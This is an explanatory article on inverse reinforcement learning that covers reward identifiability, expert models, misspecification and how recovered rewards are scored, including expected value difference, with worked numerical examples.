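# How Inverse Reinforcement Learning Papers Judge Recovered Rewards

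## Inferring a reward from behaviour and checking it against a known one

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts from behaviour and infers a reward function. This is useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to describe with a reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians, among other things. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could confidently specify how much weight to give each factor.

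An IRL algorithm always returns some function, but it is hard to check whether that function is any good, because nobody knows for certain what, say, a driver wants. Researchers therefore usually invent a reward, build an agent that pursues it, give the algorithm only the agent's behaviour, and compare the function it returns with the reward they invented. The invented reward is the *true reward*, and the function that the algorithm returns is the *recovered reward*.

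### The Markov decision process

Almost all of this work describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and action and not on the history before them. With small differences of notation, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it from these parts:

- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
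- the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $r(s,a)$, the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$ (some papers attach it to the state alone, others to the whole transition including $s'$);
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a distribution over starting states.

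Abbeel and Ng's test environment, a typical small case, is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so the agent has 16,384 possible states. The agent can try to move in any of the four compass directions, but 30% of the time the action fails and the agent moves at random. The discount factor is 0.99.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the *return* of that run is its discounted sum of rewards:

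$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of the same reward now, which is why Abbeel and Ng chose that figure for a grid of roughly that width. Since the dynamics and the policy both involve chance, two runs of the same policy can have different returns. The *value* of a policy is the average:

$$V_r^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

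where the expectation runs over starting states, actions and transitions. Writing $V_r^\pi(s)$ fixes the starting state at $s$. The subscript $r$ is easy to skip over, but it matters a great deal in IRL, where a policy built for one reward routinely gets its score from another.

An *optimal policy* for $r$ is one that no other policy beats:

$$\pi_r^* \in \arg\max_\pi V_r^\pi.$$

When the states are few enough to list, value iteration finds the optimal policy exactly. It starts with any guess $V(s)$ for every state, replaces each guess with $\max_a \left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\right]$, and repeats until the values stop changing. In each state, the optimal policy takes an action that attains this maximum.

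### The inverse problem, and how it differs from imitation

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They treated three cases. In two of them, the algorithm has the entire policy of the demonstrator, whom IRL papers usually call the "expert". One of these has a finite table of states, and the other has a state space that may be infinite. In the third case, which they considered more realistic, the algorithm has only a finite set of trajectories. They also identified a problem they called degeneracy, which is that many rewards make any given policy optimal, always including a reward of zero everywhere. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that prefers those that most clearly distinguish the observed policy from the alternatives.

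*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem more formally as finding the reward $\hat r$ that best explains either an expert's policy or a set of perfectly observed trajectories, given an MDP with its reward removed. This definition doesn't mention the true reward, so an algorithm can solve the problem by returning a reward that explains the demonstrations perfectly but is quite different from the one that produced them. Testing whether an algorithm recovers the true reward therefore holds it to a stricter standard than the definition does.

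Recovering the reward also requires more than imitation. An imitator needs only a policy that behaves as well as the expert, and Abbeel and Ng showed how to get one without finding the right reward. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $w$ is an unknown weight vector of length one or less (in the driving case, the features include "in the right-hand lane" and "has just hit another car"). The value of a policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of features that the policy collects on average. If the learner finds a policy whose $\mu(\pi)$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, the two values differ by at most $\epsilon$, so the learner's policy is nearly as good as the expert's whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that although their algorithm includes an IRL step,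 its guarantee concerns the policy, and the weights it finds may be wrong.

Poupart (2018) asks in his lecture slides on IRL why one would look for the reward at all, and answers that it transfers to new situations. In his route-planning example, a policy for a road network is a list of turns, which is no help once a bridge closes, but a preference for saving time over saving fuel still applies. Arora and Doshi add that even a different level of noise in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable while the reward stays the same. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Imitation can perform well in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, such as a closed test track, but on city streets, where the dynamics differ, the learner needs a reward that it can optimise afresh. If transfer is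 the reason for doing IRL, then a score that a good imitator could also earn is weak evidence that an algorithm has recovered a transferable reward.

### Two models of the expert

To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. The older assumption is that the behaviour comes from an *optimal expert*, who always takes an action that maximises value. This is simple, but a single mistake in the data rules out every reward under which that action is suboptimal. With enough mistakes, the only rewards left may be trivial ones, such as zero everywhere.

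The usual alternative is the *entropy-regularised expert*, who chooses better actions more often but not always. Entropy measures how evenly a choice is spread: it is zero if the expert always does the same thing in a given state and largest if all actions are equally likely. This expert maximises return plus a bonus for entropy,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big( r(s_t,a_t) - \tau \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \big)\right],$$

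where the temperature $\tau > 0$ sets the size of the bonus. The policy that does so has a closed form, the *softmax*:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\tau\right)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the worth of taking action $a$ now and continuing as the same kind of expert afterwards. It comes from a softened version of value iteration, with the maximum over actions replaced by a smooth approximation:

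$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \tau \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right).$$

If two actions in a state have $Q$ values that differ by 1, an expert at temperature $\tau = 1$ picks the better one about 73% of the time. At $\tau = 0.1$ this rises above 99.99%, which makes the expert practically optimal, and at $\tau = 10$ it falls to about 52%, which is close to chance.

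Gleave and Toyer, who fix the temperature at 1, value this model because it gives every set of demonstrations some probability, so an algorithm can treat a suboptimal action as a mistake. This matters for modelling people, who often fall short of optimal in complicated tasks. The model also makes demonstrations more informative. An optimal expert's choices show which action is best, but not by how much. For a softmax expert, the ratio of two actions' choice frequencies gives the difference in their values, since $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = (Q(s,a) - Q(s,b))/\tau$.

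Even so, the margin can be recovered only in units of the temperature $\tau$, because doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged. Hao and colleagues therefore set the expert's temperature to 1 without loss of generality, which amounts to measuring rewards in units of the temperature. There is ambiguity beyond scale, even when the policy is known perfectly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterise all the rewards that lead an entropy-regularised expert to the same policy in a given environment.

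### The standard test

The usual experiment follows a fixed order, and Abbeel and Ng's grid is an early and clear instance of it.

1. *Choose a true reward.* Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 cells. Each block had a 90% chance of a zero reward and otherwise got a random weight between 0 and 1. They rescaled the weights to add up to one, and threw away any draw with fewer than two rewarding blocks as uninteresting.
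2. *Produce the expert.* On a grid, value iteration gives the exactly optimal policy. In environments too large for that, researchers train the expert with reinforcement learning, and the expert is then only as good as the training.
3. *Sample demonstrations.* The expert runs from random starting cells and the researchers record the trajectories. Abbeel and Ng varied their number over several orders of magnitude.
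4. *Hide the reward.* The algorithm receives the MDP without its reward, together with the demonstrations.
5. *Run IRL.*
6. *Score the output against the true reward.*

Each step involves choices that affect the score. At step 4, Abbeel and Ng hid the weights but supplied the 64 block features, so the algorithm did not have to learn that reward was assigned by block. In a second version, they also gave it the list of blocks with non-zero weights, and it needed fewer demonstrations. The algorithm also had the dynamics and an exact solver. These choices are legitimate, but "recovered the reward from a handful of trajectories" can describe tasks of very different difficulty.

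At step 6 they measured both policies under the true reward and reported the learned policy's value as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over 20 random grids. Their method came close to the expert after a few demonstrations. A baseline that copied the expert's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The measure was somewhat generous, because their algorithm outputs a set of policies and they scored the best one. Picking the best requires either the true reward or a person to inspect the candidates. The score also measures only the policy's performance, so it shows that the method produced good behaviour on these grids with less data than copying needs, but not how close the recovered weights were to the true ones.

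### What goes missing with human demonstrators

Step 6 needs a true reward, so the test needs synthetic tasks. Abbeel and Ng had this problem in the same paper. For a second experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, ranging from careful driving to a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm imitated each style recognisably. But nobody had specified a reward for these drives, so Abbeel and Ng could not report a score under the true reward. Instead, they compared features and remarked that the weights "generally make intuitive sense".

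For the nasty style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the human demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy. This gap is an error if the policy is judged as imitation, but an improvement if it is judged by the stated aim of hitting as many cars as possible. A true reward would settle the question because it would also score the learned policy's different use of the lanes, which the stated aim doesn't cover.

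With human data, a researcher can still check whether the recovered reward predicts what people do. Arora and Doshi describe one such measure, the percentage of demonstrated state-action pairs that the learned policy reproduces. However, a policy that imitates the demonstrations without inferring a reward can also score well on it.

In synthetic tasks, the researcher who invents the reward usually invents the expert too, so the algorithm's assumption about how the expert behaves can be true by construction. Its assumption about the form of the reward can be too. On the grid, the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features supplied. Abbeel and Ng proved that when the true reward departs a little from that form, their method's loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest departure. There is no comparable bound for a person who is tired or wrong about the road ahead.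 How far scores on synthetic experts carry over to people has to be measured separately.

### Four questions to ask of a recovered reward

When the true reward is known, Arora and Doshi recommend judging a recovered reward by comparing the values of policies under the true reward. They argue against measuring the difference between the two reward functions, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant changes that difference but not the optimal policy. Two rewards that agree almost everywhere can also lead to very different behaviour because of the few places where they disagree. Arora and Doshi consider counting the states in which two policies differ no better, since one wrong action at a crucial state can ruin the task. Much of the field, though not all, has followed their advice, and the criteria in use fall into four families.

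*Expected value difference* measures how much true value an agent loses if it plans perfectly for the recovered reward instead of the true one. *Regret of a retrained policy* measures the same loss for an agent that has to learn its policy from the recovered reward, so it also includes the effects of imperfect training. *Direct comparison* measures how closely the recovered reward function resembles the true one, usually after removing differences that cannot affect optimal behaviour, such as scale or potential shaping (adding the discounted change in some function of the state). *Performance under changed dynamics* measures how much true reward an agent gets by optimising the recovered reward in an environment where actions have different consequences.

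## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

An evaluator applying any of these criteria has to decide which differences between the recovered reward and the true reward count as errors. Counting every difference would be unfair, because even a complete record of the expert's behaviour fits many rewards equally well. The *compatible set*, which many papers call the feasible set, contains every reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal, given the dynamics and a model of the expert. An algorithm cannot identify the true reward within this set from behaviour alone, so it can return that reward only through an additional assumption or by luck.

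Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare the ambiguity of the data with what the application can tolerate. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For someone who can compute an exactly optimal policy, a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough. If training may stop short of the optimum, the learned reward should rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

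### Changes that behaviour does not reveal

The simplest source of ambiguity is a *constant reward*, such as Ng and Russell's zero reward, which makes every policy optimal. Excluding constant rewards by hand doesn't solve the problem, because some non-constant rewards also give every policy the same value, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe another pathological family, which gives a positive reward for the expert's action in each state and zero for any other action. If the positive reward is the same in every state, the expert's policy is optimal, but the reward function only restates that policy.

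*Positive rescaling* of the reward, such as multiplying it by 5, multiplies the value of every policy by the same factor, so their order stays the same. *Adding a constant* $c$ to every reward also keeps the order if runs never end, because the value of every policy rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$, or if all runs have the same length. If the agent can end a run early, a positive $c$ makes long runs more attractive and can change which policy is best.

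*Potential shaping* starts from any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives a bonus for entering a state with high potential and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the starting term (as long as $\Phi$ is bounded):

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

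Shaping changes the values of all policies by the same amount, because the agent cannot influence where it starts, so the order of the policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal policies. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) restate the theorem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where it also says that shaping is the only class of reward changes that preserves optimal policies without knowledge of the dynamics.

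Two rewards can order policies identically under all dynamics even if shaping and rescaling cannot turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate (2022) give an example in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both rewards are nonzero only for one action in one state. The first is 1 if the agent stays there and 0.5 if it moves to a particular other state, and the second swaps these values. Under either reward, the best policy is to take that action as often as possible. This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, because the theorem concerns adjustments that are safe to add to any reward and the example concerns one particular pair.

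*Redistribution over next states* is possible when the reward depends on where an action leads. Suppose pressing a button opens one of two doors with equal probability. A reward of 1 behind each door has the same expected value as a reward of 2 behind the left door and nothing behind the right. Every policy has the same expected return under both rewards, because the agent can't control which door opens. Redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that have probability zero. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, as $r(s,a)$ does.

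Finally, the reward at *unreachable states* is arbitrary. If no policy can get to a state from the starting states, its reward affects nothing in this environment. An optimal expert's behaviour also only partly determines the reward at the many states it could reach but avoids. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in these avoided states can vary greatly, but within limits. A large reward there would make a detour worthwhile unless the transitions leading to it carried a penalty to offset it.

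For an environment where every state is reachable, Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards order all policies in the same way exactly when rescaling, shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. Keeping only the optimal policies allows far more. One can choose any new function $\psi(s)$ to serve as the value of each state, and then any reward $r'$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\big] \le \psi(s),$$

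with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. The other actions can fall short by any amount. For instance, three buttons that pay 3, 2 and 0 have the same best button as three that pay 3, 0 and 2. An agent that finds the best button does equally well with either reward. But if the 3, 2, 0 version is the true reward and an imperfectly trained agent settles for the second-best button, it earns 2 with the true reward and 0 with the altered one.

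| Change to the true reward | Same order of all policies | Same optimal policies | Same entropy-regularised expert at a fixed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a constant | No | No, all become optimal | No |
| Multiply by a positive number | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add a constant (equal run lengths) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Potential shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Redistribution over next states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
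| New values at unreachable states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any other change that keeps the optimal actions | No | Yes | No |

The entries for the constant reward assume that the true reward is not itself trivial.

### The compatible set of an entropy-regularised expert

For an entropy-regularised expert, Cao and colleagues found a formula for the entire compatible set. It follows in a few lines from the equations for the softmax policy. Since $V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, the denominator of the softmax equals $\exp(V(s)/\tau)$, and therefore

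$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and writing out $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ gives

$$r(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where the expectation runs over the next states that action $a$ leads to from $s$. Every compatible reward must have this form, with its own value function as $V$.

The surprising part is the converse, that *any* function $V$ will do. Pick one arbitrarily and define $r$ by the formula. Substituting this $r$ into the softened value iteration, the terms in $V(s')$ cancel:

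$$\tau \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]}{\tau}\right) = \tau \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\exp\left(\frac{V(s)}{\tau}\right) = V(s).$$

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one. So the chosen $V$ satisfies the equation that defines the expert's value function. Cao and colleagues then show that no other function does. They consider the gap between the true solution and $V$ at the state where this gap is smallest. The equation implies that the smallest gap is at least $\gamma$ times itself, so it cannot be negative when $\gamma < 1$. A similar argument shows that the largest gap cannot be positive, so the gap is zero everywhere. With $V$ as the value function, the softmax formula returns the demonstrated policy.

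They also give a counting argument for the result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves $n$ free numbers, one value of $V$ per state. In a grid of 16,384 states with four actions, for example, a perfectly known policy leaves 16,384 of the reward's 65,536 numbers undetermined.

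If two compatible rewards come from functions $V_1$ and $V_2$, they differ by $W(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')]$ with $W = V_1 - V_2$. This is potential shaping with $\Phi = -W$, averaged over next states. So if the temperature is known and the reward has the form $r(s,a)$, a complete policy determines the reward up to shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite tables to general state and action spaces, where the reward is identifiable up to shaping and changes on sets that the expert visits with probability zero.

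### An example with six numbers

Two compatible rewards can look very different, as a small environment shows. Each run starts with two steps at which the agent has only one action. The first step gives a reward of 10 and the second gives −10. The agent then presses L, which leads to state $x$, or R, which leads to state $y$, and both presses give a reward of 0. Leaving either state ends the run, with a reward of 1 for leaving $x$ and 0 for leaving $y$. There is no discounting.

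At temperature 1, the expert values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0, so it presses L with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.731$. A different reward gives 1 for pressing L and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, $x$ and $y$ are both worth 0, but pressing L is still worth 1 more than pressing R, so the probability is again 0.731. The second reward is the first one shaped by a potential that is −10 at the second forced step, 1 at $x$ and 0 everywhere else.

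The formula can generate any number of other compatible rewards. The proof above needs $\gamma < 1$, but Cao and colleagues give a version for runs of fixed length that allows $\gamma = 1$, as long as $V$ matches the known reward at the end (here 0). Setting $V$ to 0 everywhere gives $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the expert's log-probabilities are a compatible reward. Fu and colleagues show that a simple version of their algorithm converges to this function. They call it a valid but heavily "entangled" reward, because it scores each action by what the best policy would do under the training dynamics.

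| Compatible reward | Forced step 1 | Forced step 2 | Press L | Press R | Leave $x$ | Leave $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probabilities of the expert | 0 | 0 | −0.313 | −1.313 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards that average zero in each state | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The demonstrations impose a single constraint on these six numbers. The payments for pressing L and leaving $x$, minus the payments for pressing R and leaving $y$, must come to 1. The payments at the forced steps could be anything, since the agent has no choice there. It would be easy to look at the shaped reward and conclude that the expert likes pressing L, when the expert actually likes getting to $x$ and would press R if R led there. (A later section scores this pair of rewards under each criterion.)

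The last row of the table comes from a common way of choosing one member of the set. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that in each state the true reward, averaged over actions with fixed weights, equals a known number. Only one compatible reward satisfies this condition. With equal weights and an average of zero, the answer in the example is 0.5 for L and −0.5 for R, which is not the true reward. If the assumed averages were 10 and −10 at the forced steps, 0 at the choice, 1 at $x$ and 0 at $y$, the method would return the true reward. But someone who knew those averages would already know most of what the algorithm is supposed to find.

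Another approach is to restrict the form of the reward. Fu and colleagues show that if the true reward depends only on the state, and the algorithm searches only among such rewards, it can recover the true reward up to a constant. Their theorem requires the states to be connected in a certain way, and the example doesn't meet this condition because each state occurs only at one fixed step. A search restricted to state rewards would correctly find that leaving $x$ gives 1 more reward than leaving $y$, but it would not determine the 10 and the −10. Demonstrations from the same expert under different dynamics can also narrow the set, as a later section discusses.

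All of this assumes the policy is known exactly. With finite data, some rewards that are identifiable in principle are very hard to identify in practice. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much the expert's policy changes when the reward changes slightly in each direction of reward space. The less the policy changes, the more demonstrations the algorithm needs, and if the policy doesn't change at all, no number is enough. The directions that leave the policy unchanged come from shaping and unreachable states.

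Tran and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a higher temperature makes the expert visit more states but makes its action probabilities more even, and a lower temperature does the reverse. In the example, an expert at temperature 0.1 would press R only about once in 22,000 runs. State $y$ would still be reachable, but it would be off-support (never visited) in almost any realistic set of demonstrations.

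### The same behaviour under different expert models

The set of rewards that explain the behaviour depends on the assumed model of the expert as much as on the data. Skalse and colleagues worked out the ambiguity for three such models. If the expert is optimal and takes every optimal action with positive probability, the policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. If the expert may leave out some optimal actions, the ambiguity is greater. A constant reward then fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

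The policy of an entropy-regularised expert reveals much more about the reward, leaving only shaping and redistribution undetermined. The same is true of a *Boltzmann-rational* expert, who also chooses by a softmax. The Boltzmann-rational expert ranks actions by the value they would have if all later choices were optimal, whereas the entropy-regularised expert expects to keep choosing partly at random and values that randomness. When an algorithm is given sampled trajectories instead of the policy, the rewards of unreachable transitions are also undetermined under both models.

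A softmax expert provides extra information only because the algorithm assumes that mistakes become rarer at a known rate as they lose more reward. In the example, if the expert presses L 73.1% of the time, an algorithm that assumes temperature 1 infers a difference of 1 between the two routes. An algorithm that assumes an optimal expert must conclude that the routes are equally good, because the expert sometimes takes each of them.

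Skalse and Abate note, however, that if the expert fits either softmax model, an algorithm based on that model and given unlimited data must return a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. This guarantee covers only the environment of the demonstrations, where the remaining ambiguity does not affect the choice of a good policy.

### What a wrong expert model does to the reward

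Real demonstrators don't choose by softmax. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than discounting at the constant rate $\gamma$ per step, and that people are often sensitive to risk. They also cite Orsini and others, who found observable differences between human data and data synthesised from the standard models. An expert model that doesn't match the demonstrator is *misspecified*, and Skalse and Abate consider misspecification unavoidable outside very narrow domains.

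Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly how much mismatch is tolerable under each model. They suppose that the expert turns the true reward into behaviour by one rule, while the algorithm assumes another rule and returns a reward that would produce the same behaviour under that rule. They then ask when the returned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, or ranks all policies in the same order.

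The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates the most mismatch between how it assumes the demonstrator behaves and how the demonstrator actually behaves. It yields the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator gives every action some probability and takes the optimal actions most often in each state. It yields the right order of all policies only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, though the assumed temperature may be wrong. The entropy-regularised model likewise gets the order right only for entropy-regularised demonstrators, at any temperature. The optimal-expert model tolerates no mismatch.

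The two softmax models look similar, but confusing them can lead an algorithm to recover the wrong reward. Suppose an expert can press A, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or B, which gives no reward and leads to a state with ten exits, also unrewarded. At temperature 1, the entropy-regularised expert values the ten exits at $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ for the randomness they allow, so it presses B about 79% of the time. An algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert will attribute this preference to the reward and infer that B is worth about 1.3 more than A. An agent that optimises the recovered reward will then always press B and receive none of the true reward.

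Errors about the environment matter as well. Skalse and Abate showed that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the algorithm assumes the wrong dynamics or the wrong discount factor. They were surprised by the result for the discount factor, because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. The reason lies in potential shaping. Suppose that the algorithm assumes a discount factor $\gamma'$ but the correct one is $\gamma$. The algorithm can't rule out shaping with $\gamma'$, and under the correct discount factor this shaping no longer cancels:

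$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma'\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma' - \gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The leftover sum acts as an extra reward of $(\gamma' - \gamma)\,\Phi(s')$ for each state $s'$ the agent enters, and $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large. Restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For example, if only one transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

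These results require exact agreement, and the 2022 paper presumed that nearly correct dynamics and discount factors would give similar policies. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate replaced the yes-or-no question with a distance between rewards, and found that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, if L is worth 0.01 more than R, an expert at temperature 1 presses L 50.25% of the time. If some quirk of the demonstrator lowers this to 49.75%, the algorithm infers that R is worth 0.01 more than L, which reverses their order.

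How serious this error is depends on the measure. The reward in that case is completely wrong about which button is better, but an agent that follows it loses only 0.01. Villin and colleagues measure loss of value and find that misspecification does less harm. When the expert departs from their model, for example because the assumed temperature is wrong, their guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. A wrong temperature adds error here but not in the 2022 analysis because their score includes the entropy bonus, which makes the scale of the reward matter. So the two results are compatible. A misspecified model is a greater danger to someone who wants to know a person's preferences than to someone who wants a policy that works in the environments studied.

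Learning the expert model along with the reward would help, and Skalse and Abate review attempts to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that learning both at once from the same behaviour, with a preference for joint simplicity, always admits degenerate solutions. Shah and others learned the two in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Synthetic experts that match the algorithm

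Most tests avoid this problem by using synthetic experts that fit the algorithm's model. Fu and colleagues, for example, derive their algorithm for an entropy-regularised expert and obtain demonstrations by training a policy on the true reward. In small tabular environments, they compute policies with the softened value iteration that the theory describes. In their analysis, Tran and colleagues also assume an entropy-regularised expert, with a temperature of 1.

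This is a reasonable way to check that an algorithm works as intended, but it can't reveal a bad assumption about the expert. When the models match, the guarantee above applies, and with enough data the recovered reward must order policies correctly in the demonstration environment. A poor score then points to too little data, poor optimisation or a faulty implementation. In the example with buttons A and B, an algorithm for entropy-regularised experts and one for Boltzmann-rational experts could each score perfectly on synthetic data from the expert model it assumes. Given the same human who presses B 79% of the time, they would disagree about which button the human's reward favours.

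A harder test is to generate the demonstrations with a rule that the algorithm doesn't assume. Chan and others did this in 2021 with a range of models from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and others found that a wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

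## Expected value difference in environments that can be solved exactly

Expected value difference (EVD) is the true value lost by planning perfectly for the recovered reward. With $r$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the recovered one, it is

$$\mathrm{EVD}(\hat r) = V_r^{\pi_r^*} - V_r^{\pi_{\hat r}^*}.$$

Both values have the subscript $r$ because both are calculated with the true reward, while the recovered reward only determines the policy. The difference is zero if that policy is optimal under the true reward, and it can't be negative.

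On a small grid the computation takes three exact steps. Value iteration on $\hat r$ gives the policy $\hat\pi$. With that policy fixed, its true value in each state satisfies one linear equation per state,

$$V(s) = r(s,\hat\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\hat\pi(s))\, V(s'),$$

which a computer can solve directly. Value iteration on $r$ then gives the best attainable value, and the evaluator subtracts. No training takes place at any step, so a loss can only come from the recovered reward. (In larger environments researchers have to train the policy with deep reinforcement learning, which adds errors of its own.)

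For example, an agent in room A can stay, for a reward of 1 per step, or walk to room B, for a reward of 0. In B it can only stay, for a reward of 2 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, B is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$, so walking there from A is worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, while staying in A forever is worth 10. Suppose an algorithm recovers every reward correctly except B's, which it estimates as 1. Under the recovered reward, walking is worth 9 and staying is worth 10, so a planner using it stays in A. The true value of staying is 10 and the true optimal value is 18, so the EVD from A is 8.

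### Choices that change the number

The same recovered reward can get very different scores, depending on details that are easy to leave out of a paper.

| How the evaluator scores the example | EVD |
|---|---|
| Start in A, deterministic policy, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 8 |
| Start in B | 0 |
| Average over both rooms | 4 |
| Start in A, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 98 |
| Start in A, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0 |
| Start in A, $\gamma = 0.9$, softmax policies at temperature 1 | 3.0 |
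| The same, with the recovered reward multiplied by 10 | 7.4 |

The starting distribution determines which mistakes affect the score. Averaging over all starting states includes mistakes in states the agent would rarely reach, while a fixed start leaves them out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) defines the score as a difference between two expected returns, but the formula doesn't specify where the runs start.

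The size of the loss depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.5$, staying and walking are equally good, so the planner's mistake causes no loss.

For the softmax rows, the evaluator derives one softmax policy from each reward and compares their true returns, without the entropy bonus. The loss is smaller here because the softmax policy for the recovered reward reaches B by chance about 11% of the time and can't leave once there. Multiplying the recovered reward by 10 nearly eliminates these chance arrivals. A deterministic policy would be the same at either scale, so only the softmax version of the score depends on the recovered reward's scale.

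The score also depends on normalisation. Raw EVD is in units of the true reward, so multiplying that reward by 10 multiplies the score by 10. Abbeel and Ng avoided this by reporting a fraction of the expert's value, but that fraction changes when a constant is added to the reward. In the example, the planner gets 10 out of 18, or 56%. Adding 1 to every true reward raises both values by 10, so the same policy gets 20 out of 28, or 71%, while the difference is still 8. Shaping the true reward can also change the fraction. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) includes a proof that shaping doesn't change the difference.

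A raw score also needs a baseline to show whether the recovered reward is better than no reward at all. An agent that tosses a coin in A at every step has a true value of 17.3, so it loses only 0.7. The recovered reward leads to a loss of 8, so it is worse than no reward.

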